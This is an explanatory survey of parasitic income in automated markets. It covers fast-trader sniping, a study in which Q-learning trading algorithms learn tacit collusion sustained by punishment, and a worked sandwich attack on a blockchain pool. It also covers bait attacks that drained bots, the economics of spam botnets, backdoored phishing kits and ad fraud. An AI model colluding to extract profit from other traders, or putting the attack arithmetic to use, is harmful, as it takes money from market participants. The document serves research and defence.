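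The claim about accuracy is stronger for informed traders than for snipers. Informed traders reveal what they know by trading on it, and anyone who sees the price can learn from it. In the example with the $99 or $101 share, the first purchase raises the market maker's estimate to $100.20, and a second purchase in a row would cost $100.38. A sniper acts on news that is already public. In the London races, the median gap between the first winner and the first loser was 46 microseconds, so without the winner, a rival would usually have corrected the price about that much later.

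One way to separate service from taking is to measure the realised spread, which is what the supplier of a quote keeps after the market has moved. It compares the price of a trade with the midpoint between bid and ask a short time later. Suppliers in the London data kept a modest profit outside races, which is reasonable payment for letting customers trade immediately, but in races both the fastest firms and the slower ones made significant losses on their quotes.

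Income from private information is harder to classify. It rewards research whose findings end up in the price, but the uninformed traders who pay for that research never agreed to buy it. Whether they are better off overall depends on how much they gain from accurate prices, and the spread doesn't measure that gain.

One firm can earn all these kinds of income on the same morning, as the two mixed firms in London show on a smaller scale, so it makes more sense to classify individual trades than to label a whole firm a parasite. Some of the proceeds of sniping also go to whoever sells speed, including exchanges, which charge for fast data and for space near their computers. An exchange that earns this income depends partly on the snipers for revenue, and so has its own reason to keep the race going.

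### Learning algorithms that hold back

People designed the fast traders above to compete. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied how trading algorithms would behave if they had to learn their own strategy. In their main simulations, two algorithms knew what an asset was worth and chose how much of it to trade. The other participants were a noise trader who bought and sold at random, investors who responded only to the price, and a market maker who set it.

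The algorithms used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each kept a table with an estimated value for every order size in every situation. A situation consisted of the previous round's price, what the previous asset had been worth and what the current one was worth. After each round, the algorithm updated one entry:

New estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit just made + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

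Each algorithm usually picked the order size with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tried one at random, less often over time. The algorithms could not communicate, and neither had any information that the other existed.

The two algorithms would both earn more if both traded less, but each could gain in the short run by trading more, like rival owners of the same strategy in Farmer's model. Dou and colleagues scored the algorithms' eventual behavior from 0 (full competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel). When there was little random trading and many investors watched only the price, the algorithms averaged about 0.75 and earned profits about 10% above the competitive level.

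The two algorithms sustained their extra profit through something that resembles a threat. Both traded gently unless the last price had moved a lot, in which case they traded aggressively for about two rounds before returning to normal. When the researchers forced one algorithm to trade more for a single round, it gained and the other lost, but in the next round both traded aggressively and lost. When the researchers removed the last price from the algorithms' memory, the extra profit disappeared, which is strong evidence that this punishment was sustaining it.

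With a lot of random trading, the price was too noisy for that, but the algorithms still earned more than under competition, for a different reason. A large order that happens to coincide with a wave of random buying can lose a lot of money. The algorithm then gives large orders a low estimate and stops trying them, so the estimate is never corrected. After a lucky result, the algorithm repeats the order and soon corrects its overestimate. Both algorithms became too cautious, which raised their profits because both traded less aggressively. In this setting, neither reacted when the other was forced to trade more. The paper calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

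So two rivals can avoid some of the losses from crowding without trusting each other. The effect weakened as the number of informed traders rose, so it would probably help ten rivals less than two. The relation between the two was close to mutualism, but their extra 10% came from the rest of the market, because trading profits in this model are other participants' losses. Prices also became less accurate and trading less liquid.

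In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper itself says there was no agreement, communication or intent. His objection is strongest against the second mechanism, a shared mistake that happens to be profitable. The first has the same effect as a cartel's threats, and whoever is on the other side of the trades loses the same money whatever it is called. The name does matter in court, because investigators enforcing competition law look for communication or shared intent and would find neither here.

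The algorithms learned to stop competing away the profits from exploiting less informed traders. Each algorithm learned from its own profits rather than by copying the others. The researchers gave them the private information that made the exploitation possible, so the algorithms did not discover how to do it themselves.

The algorithms took about 20 million to 50 billion rounds to learn this, depending on the conditions. At one round a second, that is eight months to 1,600 years. Firms can train algorithms much faster in simulated markets, as some hedge funds do, but an algorithm that has learned to hold back against a simulated rival may face a real one that responds differently. A trader built on a language model would start with some knowledge of how cartels work, so it might need far fewer rounds. Experiments with Q-learning can't show whether it would use that knowledge.

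## Bots that exploit traders and other bots on blockchains

Researchers could count the races on the London Stock Exchange only because a regulator had obtained the exchange's messages. On a public blockchain, anyone can download every completed trade, including the accounts involved and the fees paid. Blockchains therefore provide the best measurements so far of whom automated traders make their money from, and of who or what makes money from those traders.

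### From pending trade to finished block

A trade on Ethereum normally waits in a public area called the mempool until it enters a block, the batch of transactions that the network adds to its record every 12 seconds. Anyone can read the mempool, and the order of trades within a block affects their prices. Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is the profit available from choosing which transactions to include in a block and in what order.

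*Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how several specialists share the work of ordering transactions. Searchers run the bots, which look for profitable opportunities among pending trades and send builders bundles of transactions in a fixed order. Builders assemble whole blocks and bid to have them used. The proposer, whose turn it is to add the next block, normally takes the highest bid, which arrives through an intermediary called a relay. By December 2025 this auction supplied over 92.5% of Ethereum's blocks.

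### A sandwich attack in numbers

Many blockchain trades go through a pool, a program that holds two assets and sets its own price. In the simplest kind, trades leave the product of the two amounts unchanged:

dollars × tokens = constant

Suppose a pool holds $100,000 and 100,000 tokens, and the token sells for $1 elsewhere. A trader pays in $10,000. The pool now has $110,000, so it keeps 10,000,000,000 / 110,000 = 90,909 tokens, and the trader gets the other 9,091. Because the price may move while the order waits, the trader has agreed to accept as little as 95% of that amount.

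A bot that sees the order can exploit this allowance:

1. The bot buys first. It pays $2,700 for 2,629 tokens, which raises the price.
2. The trader's $10,000 now buys only 8,640 tokens, 451 fewer than before.
3. The bot sells its 2,629 tokens back to the pool for $3,243.

The bot gains $543 before fees. If it had spent much more in the first step, the trader would have received less than 95% and the order would have failed.

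The trader's missing tokens were worth $451. The other $92 comes from an arbitrage bot, which profits from price differences between markets. After the trader's purchase, the token costs more in the pool than elsewhere, so the bot buys tokens at $1 each in other markets and sells them to the pool until the prices match. It makes $817, but would have made $909 without the sandwich.

The arbitrage bot earns more from this episode than the sandwich bot, but by the removal test only the sandwich bot exploits the trader. Without the sandwich bot, the trader would have 451 more tokens. Removing the arbitrage bot would leave the trader with the same number of tokens, and the next buyer would face a price of about $1.20. *Insecurity Through Obscurity* (Yang, Yaish and colleagues, 2025) counts the alignment of prices by arbitrage as a benefit to users.

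This benefit comes at the expense of the pool's investors, who would be $817 richer at the outside price if nobody corrected the pool. The arbitrage bot profits from them much as fast traders profit from market makers with stale quotes. The investors may still benefit overall, since buyers would soon avoid a pool that charged $1.20 for a $1 token. The sandwich bot's two trades provide no comparable benefit to anyone.

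Sandwiching is parasitism on traders, who usually lose little at a time. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) found a median loss of $26.85 in late 2024 among victims who had sent their trades privately. One address was the target of 28 such attacks in two months.

### Sandwiches on six blockchains

*No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough count of attacks on trades that were supposed to be safe from them. On Ethereum, these were trades that users had sent privately and never entered the public mempool. Of the other five blockchains, four limit who can see pending trades, and the fifth, Tron, processes trades in order of arrival. The study covers July 2023 to June 2026, except on Monad, which launched in November 2025.

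Heimbach and colleagues searched for bots that traded in one direction and soon reversed the trade in the same pool, with someone else's trade in between. A busy bot can produce this pattern by accident, so they kept only bots that had at least 100 apparent sandwiches, profited from at least 60% of them, and made at least a quarter of their trades as part of a sandwich.

| Blockchain | Sandwiches | Bots | Gross profit | Share paid in fees | Average fee per sandwich |
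|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $383.4 million | 10.0% | $1.36 |
| Tron | 38,567 | 12 | $901,069 | 28.7% | about $7 |
| Ethereum | 30,607 | 7 | $622,358 | 59.1% | about $12 |
| Base | 1,889 | 4 | $3,031 | 20.3% | $0.33 |
| Arbitrum | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Monad | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |

There are fewer attackers than bots. The seven bots on Ethereum appear to belong to a single entity, because they have similar code and linked funding, and most of them took over from one another within a week. The twelve bots on Tron probably belong to four entities.

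The Ethereum row also covers only a small part of the sandwich attacks on Ethereum. Heimbach and colleagues counted 1.79 million over the same three years, made by 195 bots on trades in the public mempool.

Solana's total depends on what share of a bot's trades must be sandwiches for it to count as a sandwich bot rather than a busy trader. Lowering that share to a tenth raises the total from 28.0 million to 34.9 million. Arbitrum and Monad had no qualifying bots under any threshold tried, but this doesn't show that their defences work. Arbitrum's design resembles Base's and Monad's resembles Solana's, and Solana had been running for more than three years before its first sandwich in these data. Perhaps nobody has yet seriously tried to run sandwich bots on Arbitrum or Monad.

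Dollar totals for sandwiching also need caution, because pricing errors can inflate them. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* examined an attack that a public website had credited with a $2.36 million profit. The site had used one tiny trade to value a nearly worthless token at about $5 billion per unit. Typical profits are less sensitive to such errors. They were around $10 per sandwich on Ethereum and Tron, and $3.22 on Solana, before fees.

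### What the bots pay to be first

Fees give a rough measure of how much of the bots' takings goes to whoever orders the transactions. In the worked example, a bot that paid Ethereum's average share would pay $321 of its $543 and keep $222. In food-chain terms, the transfer efficiency from Ethereum bots to those above them was below 59.1%, because Ethereum destroys part of each fee. On Solana, the true figure could be higher than 10.0% if some bots paid block producers privately.

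Heimbach and colleagues don't explain why the shares differ so much between blockchains, but their data suggest that higher transaction fees on Ethereum are part of the reason. Ethereum's two main bots of 2024 paid 86% and 53% of their gross profit in fees. The two still active in June 2026, after Ethereum's fees had fallen, paid 37% and 30%. One entity apparently owned all of these bots and rarely ran two at once, so they can't have driven up the fees by bidding against each other.

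How a blockchain orders transactions also affects how bots compete. Ethereum lets a bot pay for an earlier place, while Tron processes transactions in the order they arrive. Bots on Tron therefore probably compete with fast connections, as traders do in London, and the blockchain doesn't record what those connections cost.

Two groups of exposed trades on Ethereum show the effect of competition among bots. When a block circulates but does not become part of the permanent record, it exposes its private trades before they enter a later block. Some of these trades also appeared in the public mempool, where 87 bots attacked them. Others were visible only to bots that inspected the discarded blocks, and one bot attacked 55% of the victims in this group.

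| Where bots could see the victim | Share paid in fees | Median profit after fees |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded block and public mempool | 76% | $0.01 |
| Discarded block only | 11% | $37.31 |

Falling fees may explain part of the difference, because attacks of the second kind began only in 2025. The data also include fewer than half of the attacks, because many fees covered several attacks at once. Still, competition would produce such a gap, because when many bots can see the same victim, they outbid each other until nearly all the profit goes to whoever sells the first place in line.

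Long chains of exploitation would need victims that can lose most of their income and keep operating. These bots come close: the one that paid 86% in fees kept only about $34,000 of the $241,000 it grossed in late 2024, and its apparent owner was still running sandwich bots in 2026. But the bot chose each attack and got its place in the block in return for the fee. Builders and proposers would rank above the bot in a chart of who receives income from whom, but they don't prey on it, so only the first link in this long chain of payments is clearly exploitation.

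### Builders and their exclusive suppliers

Searchers need builders to include their bundles, and builders need valuable bundles to outbid their rivals. Zhang and colleagues measured this dependence between September 2023 and August 2025 by sorting transactions into 164,249 "order flows", one for each program that the transactions called. They counted a flow as exclusive if its payments consistently went to particular builders more than those builders' market shares would predict.

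Only 75 flows were exclusive by this test, but they supplied 71% of builders' revenue from trading. Not all of this revenue came from exploitation, since the flows include arbitrage and can include ordinary users' trades.

The block-building market became highly concentrated. In late 2022 no builder had more than 20% of the market, but by September 2024 Titan and Beaverbuild together had 87.7%. BuilderNet, a joint project of Beaverbuild and two other firms, was producing 25.5% of blocks by January 2026. Its sources of transactions were nearly identical to Beaverbuild's, so Zhang and colleagues think it mostly took over an existing share rather than restoring competition.

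Exclusive suppliers helped Titan and Beaverbuild grow, but not every builder that had them grew. One arbitrage program paid out 5,715 ether, Ethereum's currency, and sent 97.4% of its payments to a builder called "I can haz block?", which stayed small. From October 2024, the two leaders' market shares no longer moved closely with their exclusive income, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two builders had stopped depending on it. The low correlation is weak evidence for this, because a builder with large, steady exclusive income would show little correlation even if it would collapse without that income.

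The big builders could read the private trades and so could have leaked them. Heimbach and colleagues therefore checked whether the private sandwiches clustered in particular builders' blocks. No builder clearly stood out, and concentration alone doesn't show that the big builders leaked the trades.

### What protection achieved

Private sending seems to have protected most of the Ethereum users who chose it. The public mempool's share of trades fell from 60% in mid-2023 to under 20% in mid-2026, and sandwich attacks on public trades became much rarer. Heimbach and colleagues identified attacks on private trades amounting to less than 2% of the public total, although they counted only bots that specialised in private trades. *Sandwiched and Silent* found a higher rate, with 2,932 attacks on private trades in two months, but gaps in the mempool records made some public trades look private.

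The remaining Ethereum attacks seem to exploit a different weakness, the order-flow auctions run by some private channels. In these auctions, searchers bid to trade immediately after a user, usually for arbitrage, and the user gets part of the profit. Searchers need some information about the user's trade, so one service shows them selected details, another mixes real trades with decoys, and a third shows everything, but only to approved searchers. At least 62.7% of the victims appeared in the records of one or more of these services. A trade sent through two of them may be easier to attack because an attacker can combine the information each one reveals.

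That evidence is circumstantial, since a victim's appearance in a service's records doesn't prove that the attacker saw the trade there. The records for the service with approved searchers also begin only in August 2025, so they can't show whether the 2024 bots used it. But the auctions did expose many users for little benefit. In 62% of the cases that Heimbach and colleagues could test, no profitable arbitrage was available after the trade, so an honest searcher had nothing to bid on.

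Solana's operators took successive steps to limit sandwiching. In March 2024, a company called Jito shut down a service that had let searchers see some pending trades. Organisations that direct investors' funds to validators, the computers that produce Solana's blocks, later withdrew support from validators they linked to sandwiching.

| Period beginning | Event | Sandwiches per day | Share in blocks of over-represented validators | Share placed directly around the victim |
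|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Jito's service still open | 9,000 | 50% | 54% |
| March 2024 | Jito closes the service | 28,000 | 7% | 87% |
| June 2024 | Solana Foundation removes validators | 46,000 | 16% | 84% |
| February 2025 | Marinade, an investment pool, blocks validators | 26,000 | 9% | 18% |
| October 2025 | Jito's investment pool drops validators | 20,000 | 2% | 1% |

Attacks rose steeply during the first period, to more than 100,000 a day just before the closure, which the period's average doesn't show. They then dropped sharply, recovered, and later fell by more than half. These are raw counts, so a decline in trading could explain some of the later fall. The method also changed. By the last period, 96% of attacks spread their trades over more than one block, and it no longer mattered much which validator produced the block.

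Victims instead clustered among the users of a few trading apps. In the second quarter of 2025, users of one app, Axiom, made up 41.4% of victims, and in every quarter measured from then on, their share of victims was more than 13 times their share of trades. Counting only sandwiches with a single victim, to exclude bystanders, roughly halves that multiple. Of the victims using Axiom, 98.5% had trades with a marker meant to prevent front-running, but the marker works only for trades sent through Jito's bundles. Axiom may have leaked trades, or its users may favour obscure tokens in small pools, where sandwiching is most profitable.

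Tron's operators state that processing transactions first come, first served stops about 98% of front-running. Heimbach and colleagues reject this because 74% to 96% of each bot's sandwiches made money. But their data can't show who is right, because failed attempts are missing. A bot that arrives after its victim never completes the pattern they searched for. Ordinary stock market data similarly omit the losers of races.

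One bot on Base probably didn't need to see its victims' orders. The victims were three wallets running a script that sold a similar amount of ether for a different token about every two minutes, more than 230 times. The bot apparently predicted the next sale and placed its own trades in neighbouring blocks. It grossed only $206 from 239 attacks, but no method of hiding pending trades would have stopped it.

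### Bots that copy and bait other bots

A searcher who finds a profitable trade can become a victim too, because copying bots can take the pending transaction, change who receives the money and try to get their version processed first. In *The Blockchain Imitation Game*, Qin, Livshits and colleagues (2023) built a tool that does this in an average of 0.07 seconds, without understanding the original trade. Tested on past transactions from August 2021 to July 2022, it could have made $148.96 million on Ethereum and $42.70 million on BNB Smart Chain.

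Those sums are hypothetical. The simulation assumed that the copier controlled the order of transactions and always got in first. About $73.74 million of the total came from copying 35 known thefts. In those cases the copier would be stealing what the thief was trying to steal, unless it returned the money to the owners. Qin and colleagues suggest that block producers could use copying in this way to stop thefts in progress.

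Copying is an extreme form of scrounging. A price gap disappears once somebody has traded on it, so the finder gets nothing if a copier trades first. The producer–scrounger model predicts almost no producers when the finder's share is zero. Searchers survive because they can protect their trades from copiers by sending them privately and restricting who can use their programs.

Baiting exploits a bot by offering it an opportunity that isn't real. In March 2021, a trader named Worsley created a token called Salmonella and placed orders for it that looked easy to sandwich. Bots that bought ahead of those orders received only a fraction of the tokens they had paid for. Worsley made about $250,000, according to CoinDesk (2021), but the trick became less effective within days because the bots' owners adapted.

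Yang and colleagues found 104 later or similar bait attacks on Ethereum bots, with total losses of at least $2.76 million. *MEV Is a Trap and the Smartest Bots Are the Prey*, a summary by one member of the team, dates them to between 2021 and 2025. It gives two reasons why the bots are attractive targets: they store large sums in their trading programs, and they limit security checks to save computation. Thoroughly checking who is giving the program orders takes about 450 units of computation each time, while a weak check takes 8. Because bots bid away their margins, the weak check is tempting. The team's software found flaws in 1,046 of 6,554 bots and could have taken money from 394 of them.

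The theft from the bot JaredFromSubway in June 2026 was larger than all 104 attacks combined. Gizmodo's *Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot ‘Jaredfromsubway’ Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M* cites an estimate that the bot made roughly 70% of Ethereum's sandwich attacks in the year to October 2025. A month before the theft, it committed more than $1.14 million to sandwiching a trade worth a few dollars. For several weeks, the thief offered the bot trades that paid small but real profits. Each trade required the bot to let the thief's programs spend some of its money, and some of these permissions stayed open afterwards. According to Blockaid's reconstruction, the open permissions grew from about 0.007 ether to 92 ether per program before the thief used them all at once.

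Most reports put the loss at about $7.5 million. SC Media's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot loses $15 million in exploit* gives twice that, as did an account on X in the bot's name. The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026) says the account probably belonged to an impersonator, and found no security firm that had traced more than about $7.5 million.

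Traders, sandwich bots and baiters thus form a chain of exploitation with three levels, but the top level takes little. Bots' known losses to bait total about $10 million over five and a half years. Qin and colleagues cite an estimate that sandwich bots, arbitrage bots and liquidation bots (which profit from selling off the collateral of failing loans) extracted $540.54 million on Ethereum over an earlier 32 months. That suggests a transfer efficiency of at most 2% from bots to baiters. Undetected thefts would raise the figure, but they would have to total several times the known losses to bring it up to the 10% typical of marine food chains.

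### How closely AI agents resemble these bots

Most of these bots apply fixed rules to one kind of opportunity, and their market makes exploitation unusually easy. Anyone can enter without giving a name, inspect other people's balances and trades, and keep stolen money because no one can reverse a payment. By contrast, when an AI agent books a flight with a card, the seller has a name and an address, the card company can refund the payment, and nobody can push up the fare by buying just before the agent does.

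Agents that pay through x402 are more like these bots, because their payments settle on public blockchains. The seller quotes a price beforehand, so a sandwich attack on the payment itself would gain nothing, but an agent that exchanges tokens in a pool would face the same sandwich bots as a person. A thief who tricks an agent into paying through x402 can keep the money as easily as the thief who robbed JaredFromSubway.

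Two of the weaknesses don't depend on blockchains. The wallets on Base lost money because they did the same thing every two minutes, and an AI agent that restocks a warehouse on a timer may be just as easy to anticipate. JaredFromSubway lost money because a run of small, successful deals led it to leave larger permissions open. Blockaid, which sells a product to prevent such losses, argues that trading firms with automated systems run the same risk. Its argument is sound for any agent that can authorise strangers to take payments. Spending limits and expiring permissions would cap the loss even if the agent didn't detect the trap.

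AI agents may also be better than these bots at recognising a trap, or easier to fool because they act on written messages as well as prices. The blockchain records can't show which. But chains of exploitation on blockchains stayed short even where exploiters faced few legal or technical obstacles, which makes long chains less likely in markets with named sellers and reversible payments.

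## How spam and web fraud sustain themselves

Spam businesses operate in a market with named sellers and reversible payments. They advertise through unwanted email, but most of their customers pay by card, so a bank has to accept the money. The Morning Paper's *PharmaLeaks* (2016) summarises a study of four years of transaction records from three online pharmacy businesses, covering over $185 million in sales.

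### Who pays whom

In October 2010, a group of infected computers called Grum sent an email advertising Viagra. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed its link in *Click Trajectories* (2011). A Russian company had registered the web address, a machine in China directed browsers to the shop, and the shop ran on a machine in Brazil. A payment page in Turkey took the card details, and a bank in Azerbaijan collected the money. Ten days later, the order arrived from Chennai, India.

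Several specialists share this work. An operator controls a botnet, which is a network of infected computers, and may rent it to a spammer. The spammer works on commission for an affiliate programme, which runs the shop, arranges card payments and pays a supplier to post the goods. Krebs on Security (2012) reported how pharmacy programmes divided their revenue:

| Recipient | Share of a $100 sale |
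|---|---|
| Spammer who brought the customer | $30–40 |
| Drug supplier | about $7 |
| Shipping | $11–12 |
| Card processing | $10 |
| Other costs | roughly $11–22 |
| Programme owner's profit | about $20 |

The spammer pays the botnet operator out of the commission, though most of the top earners apparently ran their own botnets. An operator can buy infected computers from the people who break into them. In 2011, a thousand infected computers in Western countries cost about $200, and a thousand in Asia cost $5 to $10.

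In an income chart, the customer is at level 1, the programme at level 2, the spammer at level 3, a separate botnet operator at level 4 and the seller of infected computers at level 5. Although the chart has five levels, every payment in it is an ordinary purchase. Even the customers usually got something. Levchenko and colleagues paid for 56 test orders, and 49 arrived. The owners of the infected computers and everyone who has to deal with the spam lose the most, but they don't appear in the chart because they pay nobody in the chain.

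### One sale in 12 million emails

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how often spam leads to a sale by infiltrating a botnet called Storm. Storm's operators used intermediary machines to pass instructions to the computers that sent the spam. The researchers deliberately infected eight machines of their own, which Storm then used as intermediaries, and replaced the pharmacy links in the instructions with links to their own copy of the pharmacy. The recipients would have received the spam anyway. The copy showed an error message at the checkout, and the researchers counted each visitor who got that far as a sale.

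| Stage | Number | Share of emails |
|---|---|---|
| Emails assigned to the botnet | 347.6 million | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server | about 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days. The researchers handled only about 1.5% of Storm's computers, so they estimated that the whole campaign made about $7,000 a day. This estimate is rough because a count of 28 is compatible with a true average of about 19 to 40, some of the cards might have failed, and the study covered only one campaign by one botnet.

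Under the invasion condition, a business can survive on one sale in 12 million attempts if each attempt costs little enough. Storm's pharmacy spam earned $7.86 per million emails, or about $4 for the spammer if the programme kept half. Hiring a spammer to send a million emails reportedly cost just under $80, about 20 times the spammer's share. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's owners were probably sending the pharmacy spam themselves. It went to nearly the same mix of email providers as the spam that spread Storm to new computers, which only the owners would have sent. Their main cost would then have been the wages of two or three good programmers.

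But the $80 price may have been misleading. Criminals often rented botnets, according to *The Underground Economy of Spam*, a study of the Cutwail botnet by Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues. Dark Reading reports that Cutwail sent 87.7 billion emails in about four weeks of 2010, and that its operators had made $1.7 million to $4.2 million since June 2009. If those earnings cover about 15 months of sending at the same rate, the operators made only $1 to $3 per million emails. At prices near that level, a spammer with Storm's results could have rented a botnet and still made a small profit.

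Storm also used spam to replace the computers it lost. In a campaign disguised as electronic postcards, about one email in 265,000 led someone to run the linked site's program, which in the real campaign would have infected their computer. Kanich and colleagues estimated that Storm could gain 3,500 to 8,500 computers a day this way.

### Why the banks mattered most

A chokepoint is a supplier that many exploiters need and few others can replace. To look for one, Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010. They identified the affiliate programmes behind shops selling drugs, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software, then tried to buy something from each major programme. They paid with Visa cards, and the card issuer gave them transaction records that identified the bank collecting each payment.

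| Link in the chain | How concentrated it was | How hard it was to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Web address registration | One company had registered almost 40% of the addresses | Often under $1 per address |
| Web hosting | One provider had just over 10% of the servers | Thousands of providers, plus infected computers |
| Card payments | Three banks served over 95% of the advertised goods | Days or weeks, plus setup fees |
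| Supply of goods | 13 suppliers in the test orders | Probably easy |

Registration was concentrated too, but a spammer who lost one address could buy another within minutes. Replacing a bank took much longer, and few banks would knowingly accept such customers. Over the next four months, many programmes changed banks, but the researchers found only one bank they had not seen before.

The 95% is a share of spam rather than sales, so a programme that sent little spam but sold a lot would hardly affect it. The researchers also assumed that every shop in a programme used the same bank, though their purchases revealed only two exceptions.

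### When card networks acted against merchants

In 2011, Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods. Brand owners began making test purchases and reporting them to the card networks, which could fine the bank responsible. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked 40 programmes over two years and made 429 successful purchases. They also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints.

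All but a few of the accounts that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days. The next table shows what happened to the programme's next purchases after an account went out of use, with or without a complaint.

| What happened next | Software, no complaint (44 accounts) | Software, complaint (16) | Pharmacies, no complaint (141) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment through the same bank | 41% | 13% | 35% | 9% |
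| Payment through another bank | 41% | 50% | 47% | 78% |
| No more successful purchases | 18% | 38% | 18% | 13% |

Complaints clearly forced programmes to change banks, which was expensive. Banks commonly hold back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months, and a merchant that loses its account can lose that money, which sometimes exceeds $1 million. But pharmacies were no more likely to stop selling after a complaint than after losing an account for another reason.

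Software sellers did worse, although the 38% represents only six accounts. One software company had reported every programme it could find, then each new account those programmes opened. A Latvian bank that served several sellers also collapsed around the same time, so the complaints may not have been the only cause. One programme told its spammers it was closing until it could find another way to take payments, and a forum member wrote that all such programmes had closed.

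Some pharmacies adapted by telephoning new customers or demanding identity documents to screen out test purchases, but this also drove away real buyers. One spammer complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. Other pharmacies disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. The share of pharmacy payments carrying the wrong category rose from about 10% in 2010 to nearly 70% in the last two months of the study. Two software programmes kept their accounts by dropping the complaining company's products. This worked because only a brand's owner could complain about sales of that brand.

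By 2016, rogue payment processors were sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers, according to McCoy in *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* reported that Visa and Mastercard rarely shut down scammers, and Nilson Report's *How Criminal Merchants Launder Card Payments* reports that the problem of fraudulent merchants has worsened in recent years. Payment was a chokepoint in 2011, but it limited fraud only where someone kept making test purchases, tracing payments and complaining.

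### Criminals who defraud one another

Phishing sites imitate a bank or another trusted company to collect passwords and card numbers. A beginner can set one up with a phishing kit, a ready-made copy of the company's site that emails the kit's user whatever victims type. Some kits also send this information to the kit's author.

Cova, Kruegel and Vigna (*There is No Free Phish*) looked for these backdoors in 2008 by running 503 kits on an isolated computer. Their software filled in each kit's forms with invented details and recorded where the kit sent them. They counted a kit as backdoored if it sent any details to an email address that was not plainly visible in its code. By this test, 129 of the 353 kits offered free on underground sites (37%) and 61 of the 150 found on working phishing sites (41%) had backdoors. Twenty of the 61 sent data to addresses that also appeared in the free kits,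 so the phishers using these kits had probably not noticed the backdoors.

The writer of a backdoored kit is at level 2, the same level as the phisher who uses it, if both make their money by emptying victims' bank accounts. The writer is a scrounger, because the phisher does the work of finding a server and attracting victims. Both can have a copy of the same stolen password, but the money in the account can be taken only once, so the phisher loses whenever the writer gets there first. Cova and colleagues counted kits and not money, so the phishers' losses remain unknown.

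Kit authors can take computers as well as data. Help Net Security's *Researchers analyze 3,200 unique phishing kits* reports that the most common backdoor in a later collection gave access to the hacked server that hosted the site, so an author could use a server that someone else had broken into. Botnets had a similar weakness. Kanich and colleagues joined Storm as intermediaries and redirected part of its spam for weeks, and a rival gang could have used the same method to steal Storm's customers.

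### Advertising fraud and content farms

Spam needs a customer who buys something, but advertising fraud doesn't. Advertisers often pay each time their advertisement appears on a page, and an advertising network passes part of the money to the page's owner. A fraudster can set up a site, send bots to visit it and collect payment for advertisements that nobody saw. The advertiser is at level 1, the network at level 2 and the fraudster at level 3. Like an exchange that sells speed to snipers, the network earns a share of the proceeds, so it has less reason to look for fraud.

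Suppose that for every thousand views, the site earns $1 and the bots cost 20 cents. The fraudster makes 80 cents per thousand until the ad network notices. If the network pays a month late and cancels payments to sites it catches, the fraudster risks losing a month's income, much as a spam pharmacy risks losing the money its bank holds back.

A content farm publishes large amounts of cheap text to attract real readers, usually through search engines. If advertising pays $1 per thousand views, an article that costs $10 to write needs 10,000 views to break even. An article that a language model writes for one cent needs 10. A farm can then profit from subjects that almost nobody searches for. The advertiser may lose nothing, because a person did see the advertisement. Readers lose time, and if the farm has rewritten someone else's reporting, the original publisher may lose readers. Farms compete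 for the same searches, so views per article should fall as the number of farms grows.

The amount of automated traffic on a site is a poor measure of fraud. On the researchers' copy of the pharmacy, automated visitors made 87% of requests (not counting images) but made up only about a tenth of the addresses that arrived through a valid link. Many of these visitors seemed to belong to security systems checking links in spam.

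### What cheap text changes for spammers

Storm already made each email different cheaply, by filling templates from lists of words. If a language model could write a separate email to each person for a hundredth of a cent, a million emails would cost $100, while Storm's spammer earned about $4 per million. Sales would have to rise roughly 25-fold just to cover the cost of the writing. Better text also wouldn't have helped with the three-quarters of emails that never got past a mail server, often because the address was invalid or the sender was on a blacklist.

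Cheap text is more useful after a recipient clicks. Only one in 376 visitors to the fake pharmacy tried to buy. A chatbot that cost one cent per visitor would have added $105 to the campaign's cost. If it had raised the proportion who bought to 1%, revenue would have risen from about $2,700 to $10,200. Personalized emails can also be profitable when each victim loses more money. If a fraud takes $5,000 from each victim, emails that cost one cent each are profitable when more than one recipient in 500,000 falls for it.

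According to *Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies Increase the Impact and Resilience*, from the security company Recorded Future, AI tools make it easier to produce fake online shops in large numbers, but the scammers still need merchant accounts, and their main precaution is to hide which accounts belong to which shops. AI may help with that too, for example by preparing applications for new accounts. It could also help investigators, since an AI agent could make test purchases under many identities and answer the confirmation calls with which pharmacies screened out test buyers.

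### What it costs to keep email usable

Spam made up 80–90% of all email for several years, according to Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013), but it never destroyed email. Filters hid most of it from users. In Kanich and colleagues' tests, about 7 in every 100,000 pharmacy emails reached a Gmail inbox, and none reached a Hotmail one. This might suggest that an agent economy could also tolerate a large population of weak parasites.

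But the parasites' low income is a poor measure of the damage they do. Reiley and Rao (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that society lost $100 for every dollar of profit to a spammer. According to Conversable Economist, they put the total cost to businesses and consumers at about $20 billion a year, which implies profits of about $200 million. A chart of income in the email economy would show spammers as a minor group and leave out nearly all of the harm, because most of it was lost time and computing, which nobody received as income.

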